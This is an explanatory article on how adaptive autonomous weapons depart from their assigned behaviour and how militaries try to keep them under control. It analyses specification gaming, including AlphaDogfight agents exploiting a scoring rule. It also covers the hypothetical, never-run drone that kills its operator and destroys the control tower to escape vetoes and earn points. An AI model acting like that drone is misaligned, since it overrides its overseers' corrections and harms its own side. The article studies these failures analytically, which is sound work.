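# Control of adaptive autonomous weapons that depart from their assigned behaviour

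## What adaptive autonomous weapons are and what counts as a departure

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some autonomous weapons are also adaptive, meaning that they change their behaviour in response to circumstances. Such a weapon may choose a new route when its radio link drops, recognise a vehicle in a setting that its training images never showed, or, in principle, keep learning after it enters service. This adaptability is useful on a battlefield that nobody could map in advance, but it makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict and therefore harder to keep within what its commander intended. Engineers and governments have responded with testing, limits that operate during the mission, human supervision, shutdown devices and legal rules. How much these measures can achieve depends on the kind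 of weapon and on why it departs from its assigned behaviour.

### Who selects the target

States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and much of the public debate uses US terms from the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

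The department sorts weapons by what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. The weapon may still handle other tasks by itself, such as tracking the target, timing the shot and steering the last stretch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which home in unaided on a target that a human has identified.

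By the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon needs no operator after activation, either to choose its targets or to attack them. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out the whole mission while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon with no supervisor. Military writers often describe the human as "on" the loop when supervising a weapon, "out of" the loop when there is no supervision, and "in" the loop when the weapon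 engages only targets a person has selected.

The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A thirty-year-old design can therefore count as autonomous while a far more capable drone does not. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that when an Altius drone finds a possible target, an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Used this way, the Altius is semi-autonomous, even if it could attack without an operator's decision. A military can therefore change a weapon's category by changing its operating procedures, without building a new weapon.

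Adaptation makes it even harder to tell whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. The department lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the definition does not settle whether an operator selected those targets. The question would not arise if the drones ended the attack when the formation broke apart.

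### Three kinds of adaptation

The simplest kind of adaptation is replanning during a mission. The software does not change, but it chooses actions based on sensor data, so the same program can produce a different flight each time. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, each quadcopter could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal. Operators had chosen the final target groups on their screens, so weapons that are not autonomous can also replan.

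A second kind is generalising from training. Engineers train a model on examples, typically images, and then freeze it. In use, the model has to classify scenes it was not trained on, and its success depends on how well the patterns it learned apply to them. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), a summary of a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described machine learning in weapons as still experimental because of basic problems with predictability. Armies have since deployed it. The Spiderweb drones used computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to strike) that reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets without any operator. An enemy's assessment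 is weaker evidence than a technical inspection, but this one is specific about what the weapon does.

Learning after fielding goes further, because the model keeps changing in service. Two weapons of the same type could behave differently after a month at the front, and neither would behave quite like the one the testers examined. Public descriptions of the Harpy, the Altius, the V2U and the Spiderweb drones do not mention this ability, and there is no good public evidence that any fielded weapon has it.

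Adaptation does exist in a slower form, in which developers retrain a model between missions and can test the new version before anyone flies it. More than 100 companies can now use Ukrainian combat footage to train AI that hunts enemy drones, according to a June 2026 post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The Congressional Research Service interprets the US directive as requiring a system to be tested again whenever machine learning changes its operating state, but a weapon that learned in flight would be in an untested state after its first update.

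### Failure and unintended engagement

A departure is any behaviour outside what the commander assigned, including a failure or refusal to do what was assigned. The assignment includes the target and the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions within which people have designed, tested and permitted it to act. A weapon also departs if it follows the literal instruction but not the commander's intention.

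The Department of Defense uses two narrower terms. A "failure" is an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The department lists possible causes including human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications, cyber-attack, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

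The first term concerns the condition of the system and the second concerns who or what gets hit. The department links them by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. This does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything.

Failure and harm can occur separately. A drone whose motor dies over an empty field has failed but harmed nobody. Harm without failure occurred in the Iraq war on 22 March 2003, when a US Army battery armed with Patriot anti-aircraft missiles shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

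The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria. Its transponder, which should have answered the signal, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, followed their rules of engagement for self-defence, and fired.

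The software had applied its criteria correctly, and the interceptor hit the object that the crew had engaged. The inquiry's contributory factors included only one equipment failure, in the Tornado's transponder. The rest concerned how people had set up and used the system: criteria that should have been "much tauter" given the known Iraqi threat, rules of engagement, training, missing identification codes, and a battery without access to the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still in transit. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes that automatic systems will work within the parameters people give them.

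Humans launched that missile, so this was not an autonomous engagement. But an autonomous weapon with the same criteria for firing would also have found them met, and it would have had no crew who might have waited. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The system performed as designed but not as anyone intended, so the episode could be called a failure under the department's definition. That stretches the word, though, and gives an engineer little idea of what to fix.

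### Five kinds of departure

A more useful sorting goes by cause, because the remedies differ. A better circuit board does nothing for a badly written target list.

| Kind of departure | What happens | Does the weapon work as built? | Among the department's listed causes of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part breaks, or the code contains a mistake | No | Yes |
| Error in unfamiliar conditions | The weapon meets a situation outside its training or design and misjudges it | Yes | Yes, as "unanticipated situations" |
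| Pursuit of a badly stated objective | The weapon satisfies its instructions, which do not match what the commander wanted | Yes | Not by name |
| Interference by an adversary | An opponent jams, deceives or hacks the weapon | Yes under deception, no after a successful hack | Yes |
| Refusal | A rule or a learned disposition prevents an assigned action | Yes, if designers wrote the rule; hard to say if training produced the disposition | Not by name |

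Most of the causes on the department's list are malfunctions or enemy interference, so a weapon that follows a poor instruction perfectly does not fit the list well. This makes the two omissions significant, although the list is open-ended and "human error" could stretch to cover a badly stated objective.

Error in unfamiliar conditions and pursuit of a badly stated objective are easy to confuse, because nothing is broken in either case. According to the World Economic Forum summary, autonomy depends on whether developers can express the intended task as a mathematical problem and whether they can map or model the operating environment in advance. If the model of the environment is inadequate, the weapon misjudges what is in front of it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed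 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that it can cause AI weapons to misclassify targets. If the statement of the task is inadequate, the weapon may judge the scene correctly and still do the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* is the extreme form, in which a system satisfies the literal objective in a way its designers did not want. The Patriot case is mainly an example of badly stated criteria, though the criteria would have done no harm that night if the Tornado's transponder had not malfunctioned.

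A weapon's behaviour counts as refusal when its commander has ordered an action that it is able to perform, but a rule or disposition inside the system prevents the action. US policy requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to end the engagement or ask an operator for more input, so a drone that turns back at the edge of its permitted area is carrying out its assignment. From the ground, both cases look like a jammed receiver or a dead battery because the weapon does not fire, so telling them apart requires a record of what happened on board.

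### The reported Ukrainian test

Such a record is missing from the most discussed recent use of an autonomous weapon. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an article by Matthew Sparkes about a Ukrainian test two years earlier; the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) is a notice of that article under the same title. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In this account Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they switched to an AI-controlled "Terminator mode", searched a set area and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones reportedly had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

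Human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) retells this as two Russian soldiers killed and a confirmation from the manufacturer.

The claim that the ten drones killed Russian soldiers rests on one named person, whose company makes drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim is an inference from what was seen on the later flight. There are no public figures for how many of the drones hit anything, or for what they flew past. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report based on coverage in Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked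 targets compared with human pilots.

This may not have been the first such case. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack on people, though officials at the same press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

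If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones did not depart from their assignment, which was to destroy everything in an area. That assignment covered a Ukrainian patrol or a civilian who wandered in as much as it covered a Russian soldier. If the drones had attacked the patrol or the civilian, they would have worked as built and still produced an unintended engagement, with no operator able to see it or stop it. Investigators would have had trouble establishing the cause afterwards because, as Mako points out, weapons that fly without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds to examine.

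## Why flexibility and predictability pull against each other

If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the Ukrainian test is right, the drones were predictable in that they would attack whatever they found. A commander who wants a weapon to spare some of what it finds has to let it classify what it detects. If the weapon must also keep working after the enemy moves, hides or jams its radio link, it must be free to choose its own route and timing. Each of these freedoms makes the weapon useful in more situations, including some in which nobody has checked its behaviour.

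### Fixed rules and free search

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes two senses of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if its user knows the process by which it carries out a task, and in the broad sense if the user knows what outcome will result. Reliability is a separate measure of how often the system fails. An anti-personnel landmine follows a very simple rule, which is that weight or movement sets it off. It can be reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because an engineer can explain exactly how it works, but it is unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody can say who will step on it.

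Anti-radiation missiles have a similar weakness. They generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot distinguish military transmitters from civilian ones. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, calls the result "predictable misbehavior" and blames the people who fire such a missile where both kinds of transmitter are operating.

Fixed rules work well when a weapon's surroundings contain little that it could mistake for a target. The Phalanx system on US warships shoots down incoming missiles by itself, and it is no better than a landmine at telling a civilian object from a military one. Many states have banned landmines, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn attributes the difference to context, since hardly anything at sea except an attacking missile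 flies low and fast towards a warship.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military wanted a weapon that could find and destroy mobile missile launchers, which hid, fired and drove off. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the attempt in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders there thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link to an operator could have addressed this concern, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something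 new to attack.

Freedom to search was enough to undermine confidence in that weapon, even though it did not learn or improvise its target list. Machine learning adds uncertainty because users often cannot trace how a trained model reached its output. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions.

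### The always/never problem

Nuclear commanders have faced a related conflict for more than seventy years. Their weapons must always be available when the legitimate authority orders their use, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first and destroy them. The weapons must also never go off by accident or without authority. Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations at Duke University, called this the "always/never dilemma" in testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

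Measures that increase flexibility can reduce predictability, and vice versa. If a president authorises lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer is more likely to start a nuclear war. A lock that needs a code protects against thieves and rogue officers, but it also disables the weapon if the code does not arrive. In Feaver's terms, the system would then "fail impotent" when it should merely fail safe.

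A milder form of the same conflict explains why the Department of Defense adds that minimising failure "does not mean" never engaging targets. A drone that never fires is safe for bystanders but useless to the soldiers relying on it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, though. Nuclear safeguards mostly check whether the right person gave the order and whether the warhead has gone through the physical sequence of a real launch, such as the expected spin and changes in altitude. Engineers can specify those conditions in advance. It is harder to specify how an autonomous weapon should tell whether the truck ahead is carrying ammunition or families, and a valid launch code does not help it do so.

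Feaver also describes a "paradox of control" that probably applies to drones. When senior commanders impose restrictions that stop subordinates from doing their jobs, they find ways around the restrictions, and the commanders may not know. A unit whose drones keep returning without firing would have a strong reason to loosen the settings. An overcautious weapon could therefore be less predictable to the people who approved it than one with more reasonable limits.

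### When a strike is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how the two sides trade off. Suppose that a correct strike is worth *B*, compared with holding fire, and that a wrongful strike costs *C*. If the probability that the target is valid is *p*, the average result of striking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be (*C*) relative to the benefit of a correct strike (*B*). If the two are equal, the weapon should strike whenever the target is more likely valid than not. The threshold can be low for defence against a missile about to hit a crowded ship, because *B* is very large when holding fire could mean losing the ship. For a drone hunting trucks near a town, a commander might consider a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as a correct strike is good. Then *C* = 99*B*, and the threshold is 0.99.

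Now suppose the drone flies somewhere unfamiliar and reports a 0.99 probability that each target is valid, but only 80 per cent are. In 100 strikes it gains 80*B* from the correct ones and loses 20 × 99*B*, or 1,980*B*, from the wrongful ones. The net loss is 1,900*B*, or 19*B* per strike. Each percentage point by which the true probability falls below the 0.99 threshold adds *B* to the average loss per strike, so even a drone that is right 98 per cent of the time does more harm than good.

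The harm comes from the false report of 0.99. If the drone had correctly reported 0.80, it would have held fire. Its commander would have lost the benefit of some strikes, but nobody would have died by mistake. A weapon that is poor at recognising targets can therefore still be fairly safe if it reports its uncertainty correctly. Engineers call this calibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of systems that detect objects in images, gives the standard example that a detector is calibrated if its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time.

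Calibration often fails when conditions change, according to the survey. The detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can differ between types of object or parts of the image. An underconfident weapon passes up good targets, a failure on the "always" side. Overconfidence is the deadlier error, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that models often show it on images that differ from their training data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration worsens under such shifts even where models keep part of their accuracy, so accuracy is not a dependable warning sign.

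Flexible use makes this more likely because it takes the weapon into more kinds of places, and a change in how common the targets are can be enough on its own. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of missile launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles. Where half the vehicles are launchers, 99 per cent of flagged vehicles are valid targets. If the drone extends its search to an area where only one vehicle in 25 is a launcher, the figure falls to about 80 per cent. The detector's error rates have not changed, and if nobody has corrected its scores for the new area, its confidence score is still 0.99.

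Commanders cannot measure *B* and *C* precisely, and the calculation omits the law of war's ban on directing attacks at civilians, however large the expected military gain. *C* also varies by location, and is higher for a truck outside a school than for the same truck in an empty field. A drone that chooses its own route can reach the school while still using a threshold set for the field, and 0.99 may be far too low there.

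### Trust without predictability

Soldiers who fight beside a weapon have to decide whether to rely on it, and *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) argues that autonomy removes the usual grounds for doing so. People trust equipment because it is predictable and reliable, but the paper argues that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war.

*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of talk slides by Roff and Danks, distinguishes two kinds of trust. "Thin" trust means knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar situations. It is all a soldier needs from a rifle. "Thick" trust means knowing why someone will act, and soldiers need it from one another because training cannot cover every situation they will meet. An autonomous weapon undermines thin trust because it can do new things even in a familiar setting.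 It also has no human beliefs or desires from which a soldier could work out its next move, so thick trust is difficult too. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

The argument that flexibility and predictability conflict concerns machines that recognise changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. It applies less to a missile that only corrects its course. It does not depend on learning after deployment, since a system that has stopped learning but still makes plans can also surprise its users.

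Other writers set a lower standard for trust. The British defence think tank RUSI defines trust in AI as certain expectations about its behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members base their trust in AI partners on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. This suggests that soldiers can come to trust a machine without understanding its values. It does not refute Roff and Danks, who are concerned with the kind of trust that appropriate and ethical use requires, because people can trust a machine that does not deserve it.

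*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a better objection, that combat dogs and human soldiers can be highly reliable even though they are opaque. It also points out that predictability depends on who is predicting, since a dog that baffles a stranger may be easy for its owner to predict. If this is right, users with enough experience of a weapon's behaviour do not need to know the reasons for it.

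Experience is a good guide only in conditions like those in which people gained it. Calibration has the same limit. A record of correct scores gives soldiers reason to believe the next one only in settings the record covers. Understanding the weapon's reasons would help most outside those settings, so Roff and Danks are right about the gap, even if they demand too much elsewhere.

Three ways to close this gap have been proposed, and armies may need all of them. A specialist could work with the weapon as a handler works with a dog. The whole unit could train with it, perhaps on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. The first two depend on the weapon staying much the same after the training, and a major software update could leave the handler with a weapon that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

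### The comparison with soldiers

Armies already send unpredictable agents into battle. Corn even calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems, because they must use their own judgement and no training can reproduce every demand of combat. Nobody thinks their unpredictability makes it unlawful to employ them. The reply to Roff and Danks is that if unpredictability is acceptable in a soldier, it should not disqualify a machine.

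Soldiers also make mistakes. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that Work cites, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and human operators made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes this to commanders being overloaded by simultaneous threats and thinks better automated processing might have prevented it.

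Soldiers' freedom is tolerable because of the way armies direct it. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Armies emphasise "commander's intent" because it lets subordinates work out what the commander would have wanted if the situation changes. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge does not need a separate instruction for what to do if refugees start crossing it.

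Corn describes how initial training teaches recruits to use force on command and to hold back on command, even when instinct urges the opposite. Unit commanders then continue the training and set an example, and they can face criminal liability if they fail to prevent their subordinates' war crimes. Soldiers remain free to use their own judgement, but many people shape it, both during initial training and afterwards.

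Corn does not think commanders can do the same with a truly autonomous weapon. They have to take its judgement largely on faith when they release it. The nearest human equivalent is a replacement who arrives at the front straight from basic training, and even that recruit starts absorbing the unit's habits on the first day. Corn concludes that most of the work of ensuring lawful behaviour has to move to the weapon's development and purchase, starting with a precise definition of the effect the military wants, the method and the limits on use.

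Armies now have more opportunity to correct a weapon after fielding than Corn allowed for, because developers can retrain models on combat footage between missions. But retraining is slower and less direct than an officer correcting a soldier in person. Developers need examples of the mistake, and the correction may change other behaviour unintentionally. Copies of a model also share its errors, so a bad rule of thumb in a drone's software endangers people wherever the army sends that version, whereas a soldier's bad rule of thumb endangers the people near that soldier.

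The kind of mistakes a weapon makes matters as well as the number. The ICRC warned in 2019 that image-recognition systems make errors a human never would, because the systems do not understand meaning or context. Such errors are harder for a commander to plan for than those of a tired, frightened young soldier, which a commander can often guess in advance.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide where and when to use them. This resembles mission command without the discussion, in that the commander sets the purpose and limits in advance and a trained staff takes responsibility for the plan. Deveraux's account is convincing for a weapon with a narrow task. But the more the result depends on choices the weapon makes after launch, the less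 those earlier decisions determine it. The commander still controls which mission the weapon is given, but not much of what happens during it.

The comparison with soldiers therefore shows that unpredictability alone is not a reason to reject a weapon, but it doesn't show that a machine's unpredictability is as manageable as a soldier's. Governments seem to have noticed this difference. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, finds that regulatory discussions focus on people's ability to ensure specific or tightly limited behaviour, and hardly mention trusting the system to behave.

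### Whether better engineering can improve both sides

For a given weapon, more flexibility almost always means less predictability. If a commander adds another district or another six hours to the mission, the weapon will probably meet something new, and nobody will have gained any evidence about how it will respond. The ICRC likewise says that limits on the task, area, duration and environment make the consequences more predictable.

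A new design can improve both flexibility and predictability. Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. A sensor that blocks detonation unless the warhead undergoes the motions of a real launch protects against accidental detonation if a bomb is dropped, and it need not interfere with a proper order. Feaver believes that earlier leaders found ways to improve the whole command system without making the always/never dilemma worse.

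Machine learning has made comparable gains. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites findings by Wiles and colleagues that larger models, trained on more data, tend to be both more accurate and better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. Training methods also help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested one on two standard image collections, and its calibration error was lower than that of most rival methods at every level of distribution shift tested. *CALIBER* (2026) improved language models' confidence estimates on unfamiliar question sets, though calibration there remained difficult. None of these tests involved an enemy trying to make the model confident and wrong.

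Flexibility can even make outcomes more predictable. People understand how a landmine works but cannot foresee who will set it off. A drone that detects a school bus entering the target area and breaks off the attack works in a far more complicated way, but its commander may have a better idea of who will be hurt. For this reason, Work expects AI to reduce mistaken identification, while warning that it is still brittle in unexpected circumstances. Engineers can also place fixed limits around a flexible system, so that it adapts only within boundaries people have checked.

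Whether bystanders benefit depends on how armies use the improvement. If engineers halve a detector's false-alarm rate and commanders then send it past twice as many civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrongful strikes stays the same. The Pentagon refused that trade-off with its launcher-hunting weapon in peacetime, but an army that is losing ground may choose differently.

A better detector still needs evidence from the place where it will operate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that recalibrating a detector is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions, because the usual techniques assume that the calibration examples resemble what the system will meet. Reconnaissance flights can supply some of these examples. Without such flights, an army may have to examine what its weapons have already hit to learn that a confidence score of 0.99 meant only an 80% chance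 of being correct.

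## How a weapon comes to depart from its assignment

Inspecting what a weapon hit can reveal a mistake, but often not where in the mission the mistake began. For example, a drone might be ordered to destroy the missile launchers in a stretch of woodland within an hour, without crossing the river to the east. Before the flight, people have to turn the order into an objective that a computer can pursue. The drone then has to recognise a launcher, plan its route and carry out the attack. Even if the objective is sound and each of these three steps independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the mission succeeds only about 86 per cent of the time. An early mistake can also lead the drone to attack the wrong object even if every later step works correctly.

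### Turning an order into a score

Suppose engineers give the drone one point for each strike on an object its camera recognises as a launcher. A burnt-out launcher still looks like a launcher but does not move or shoot back, so the drone can collect points by hitting wrecks. This would be specification gaming, because the score would rise while working launchers survived.

The AlphaDogfight contest showed how strongly a score can shape behaviour. Eight teams developed software to fly simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final in August 2020. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Next Web (2020) reported that Heron used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural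 network tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher score.

The team behind Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, described the scoring. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone, two degrees across, in front of its own nose. The opponent had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

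(3000 − *d*)/2500

An opponent at 1,000 feet therefore lost health four times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. The gun did no damage at less than 500 feet, but the formula included no penalty for being that close.

Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that pilots in Air Force and Navy training contests normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face each other head-on. The rule prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The human finalist had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade these attacks, but lost all five fights without firing a shot.

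Whether this was specification gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. The agency praised the "aggressive and precise" flying, and the tactic was a correct way to win the simulation. In a real F-16 with a person inside, the same tactic would satisfy the scoring formula while ignoring the pilot's safety, which every instructor assumes matters. It might still suit a cheap uncrewed aircraft that a commander is willing to lose in exchange for an enemy fighter, but the formula did not distinguish between these cases.

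It also does not show everything that Heron rewarded during training. Lockheed Martin's team found the contest score too sparse to learn from, because an untrained agent may never get its opponent into the cone. The team therefore used expert knowledge to add rewards for intermediate steps. Such rewards speed up learning, but each one gives the agent another goal that it may meet in a way the designers did not want.

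DARPA then planned to move to real aircraft, with software handling the dogfight while a pilot on board concentrated on wider strategy. Pope and colleagues note that the programme culminated in a live exercise with full-scale aircraft. Near misses do not affect the result in a simulator that does not score them, but real jets can collide. Engineers preparing for live flights therefore have to include safe separation in the objective or enforce it separately.

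Specification gaming tends to look like success because the scores go up. Only somebody who knows the task well, such as a fighter pilot watching a 100-foot pass, notices that the method is wrong. The agent cannot find the fault by checking its score, because it has learned to raise that score. Detecting the problem takes a second measurement that was not used in training, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft. Testers have a chance to see a habit that an agent acquired in simulation, since it will probably show up again in simulated fights. But a planner that searches for new solutions during a mission may find a bad one for the first time over the battlefield.

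### The drone that "killed its operator"

The events in the best-known story of a weapon gaming its objective never happened. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts how Hamilton described a drone that earned points by destroying enemy air defences, while a human operator could veto its attacks. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When it was instructed not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that the operator used to override it.

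The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said it had been a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said, arguing that the outcome was plausible anyway.

Suppose the drone in the story finds ten sites worth one point each and the operator vetoes three. The drone earns seven points if it obeys and ten if it first gets rid of the veto. If killing the operator carried a two-point penalty, the drone would still earn eight by doing so. A 100-point penalty would protect the operator, but the drone could still gain by destroying the tower that transmits the veto, unless the designers penalised that too. The designers could instead award a point for every vetoed site. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator, but it could earn extra points by proposing sites it expected the operator to reject.

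The thought experiment therefore identifies a real flaw in one kind of objective, but it provides no evidence of how often trained systems would act on that flaw. A drone could do so only if its training or planning software connected the operator with the lost points and its available actions included attacking its own side. A missile that homes in on a fixed list of radar signals cannot make that connection.

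Critics used the story to argue for meaningful human control over weapons. Wood points out that the drone was already under human control, since the operator could veto each attack. The problem was that obeying the veto lowered its score. Wood also thinks that finding such behaviour during development is a reason to fix the weapon rather than abandon it, partly because armies want machines that find new ways around obstacles. That is reasonable, but it also means designers cannot remove the problem simply by training inventiveness out of the weapon.

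If a real drone did this, people nearby might first suspect an enemy attack, because the operator would lose the link to the drone while the strikes continued. The drone's own record would show an unusually high score for the mission.

### When the surroundings differ from the training

Even if its objective is sound, the launcher-hunting drone still has to recognise a launcher. It may fail when the scene differs from its training images, a problem called distribution shift. If those images came mostly from summer fields, the drone may miss a launcher under snow and netting. It may also mistake a logging truck for a launcher, and attack a civilian, if no training image included that type of truck.

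The AlphaDogfight agents would have faced a large shift in any real aircraft, because the simulator gave them the opponent's position and speed without sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) noted that such perfect information never exists in actual combat. Noise could considerably affect aim, since at 500 feet the edge of the two-degree cone is only about nine feet from its centre line. A sensor that misplaced the opponent by ten feet could show it in the middle of the cone when it was outside. The simulator never produced such errors, so the agents could not learn to allow for them.

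Navigation can suffer in the same way. The AI version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone, navigates by camera and does not need satellite signals, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser whom the Russian outlet Lenta.ru quoted in September 2026. This protects it from interference with satellite navigation. But a drone that compares the ground with stored pictures needs the two to match, and snow or heavy shelling could change how the ground looks.

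Some failures in new conditions are obvious. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line, according to a retired general's CNN interview, which Wood quotes. The apparent cause was a coding mistake in handling the change of date, and the pilots knew at once that something was wrong. A learned classifier under distribution shift usually gives no such sign. It still produces a label and a score, and a drone that mistakes a logging truck for a launcher flies towards it as steadily as it would towards a real launcher.

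The weapon can sometimes detect the shift itself, using software that compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. This should work for fog or snow, which change the whole image. It is less likely to help with the logging truck, which may closely resemble a launcher and not differ enough from the training data to trigger the alarm. People also need to decide in advance how the weapon should respond to an alarm, because a drone that turned back whenever a scene was slightly new would rarely finish a mission.

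### Deception by an opponent

An enemy can deliberately make the conditions of use differ from those in training. The enemy may want the weapon to be wasted on a decoy, overlook a real target, or attack something its commander would have spared. Camouflage and decoys have long fooled human soldiers, but a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone that runs the same model.

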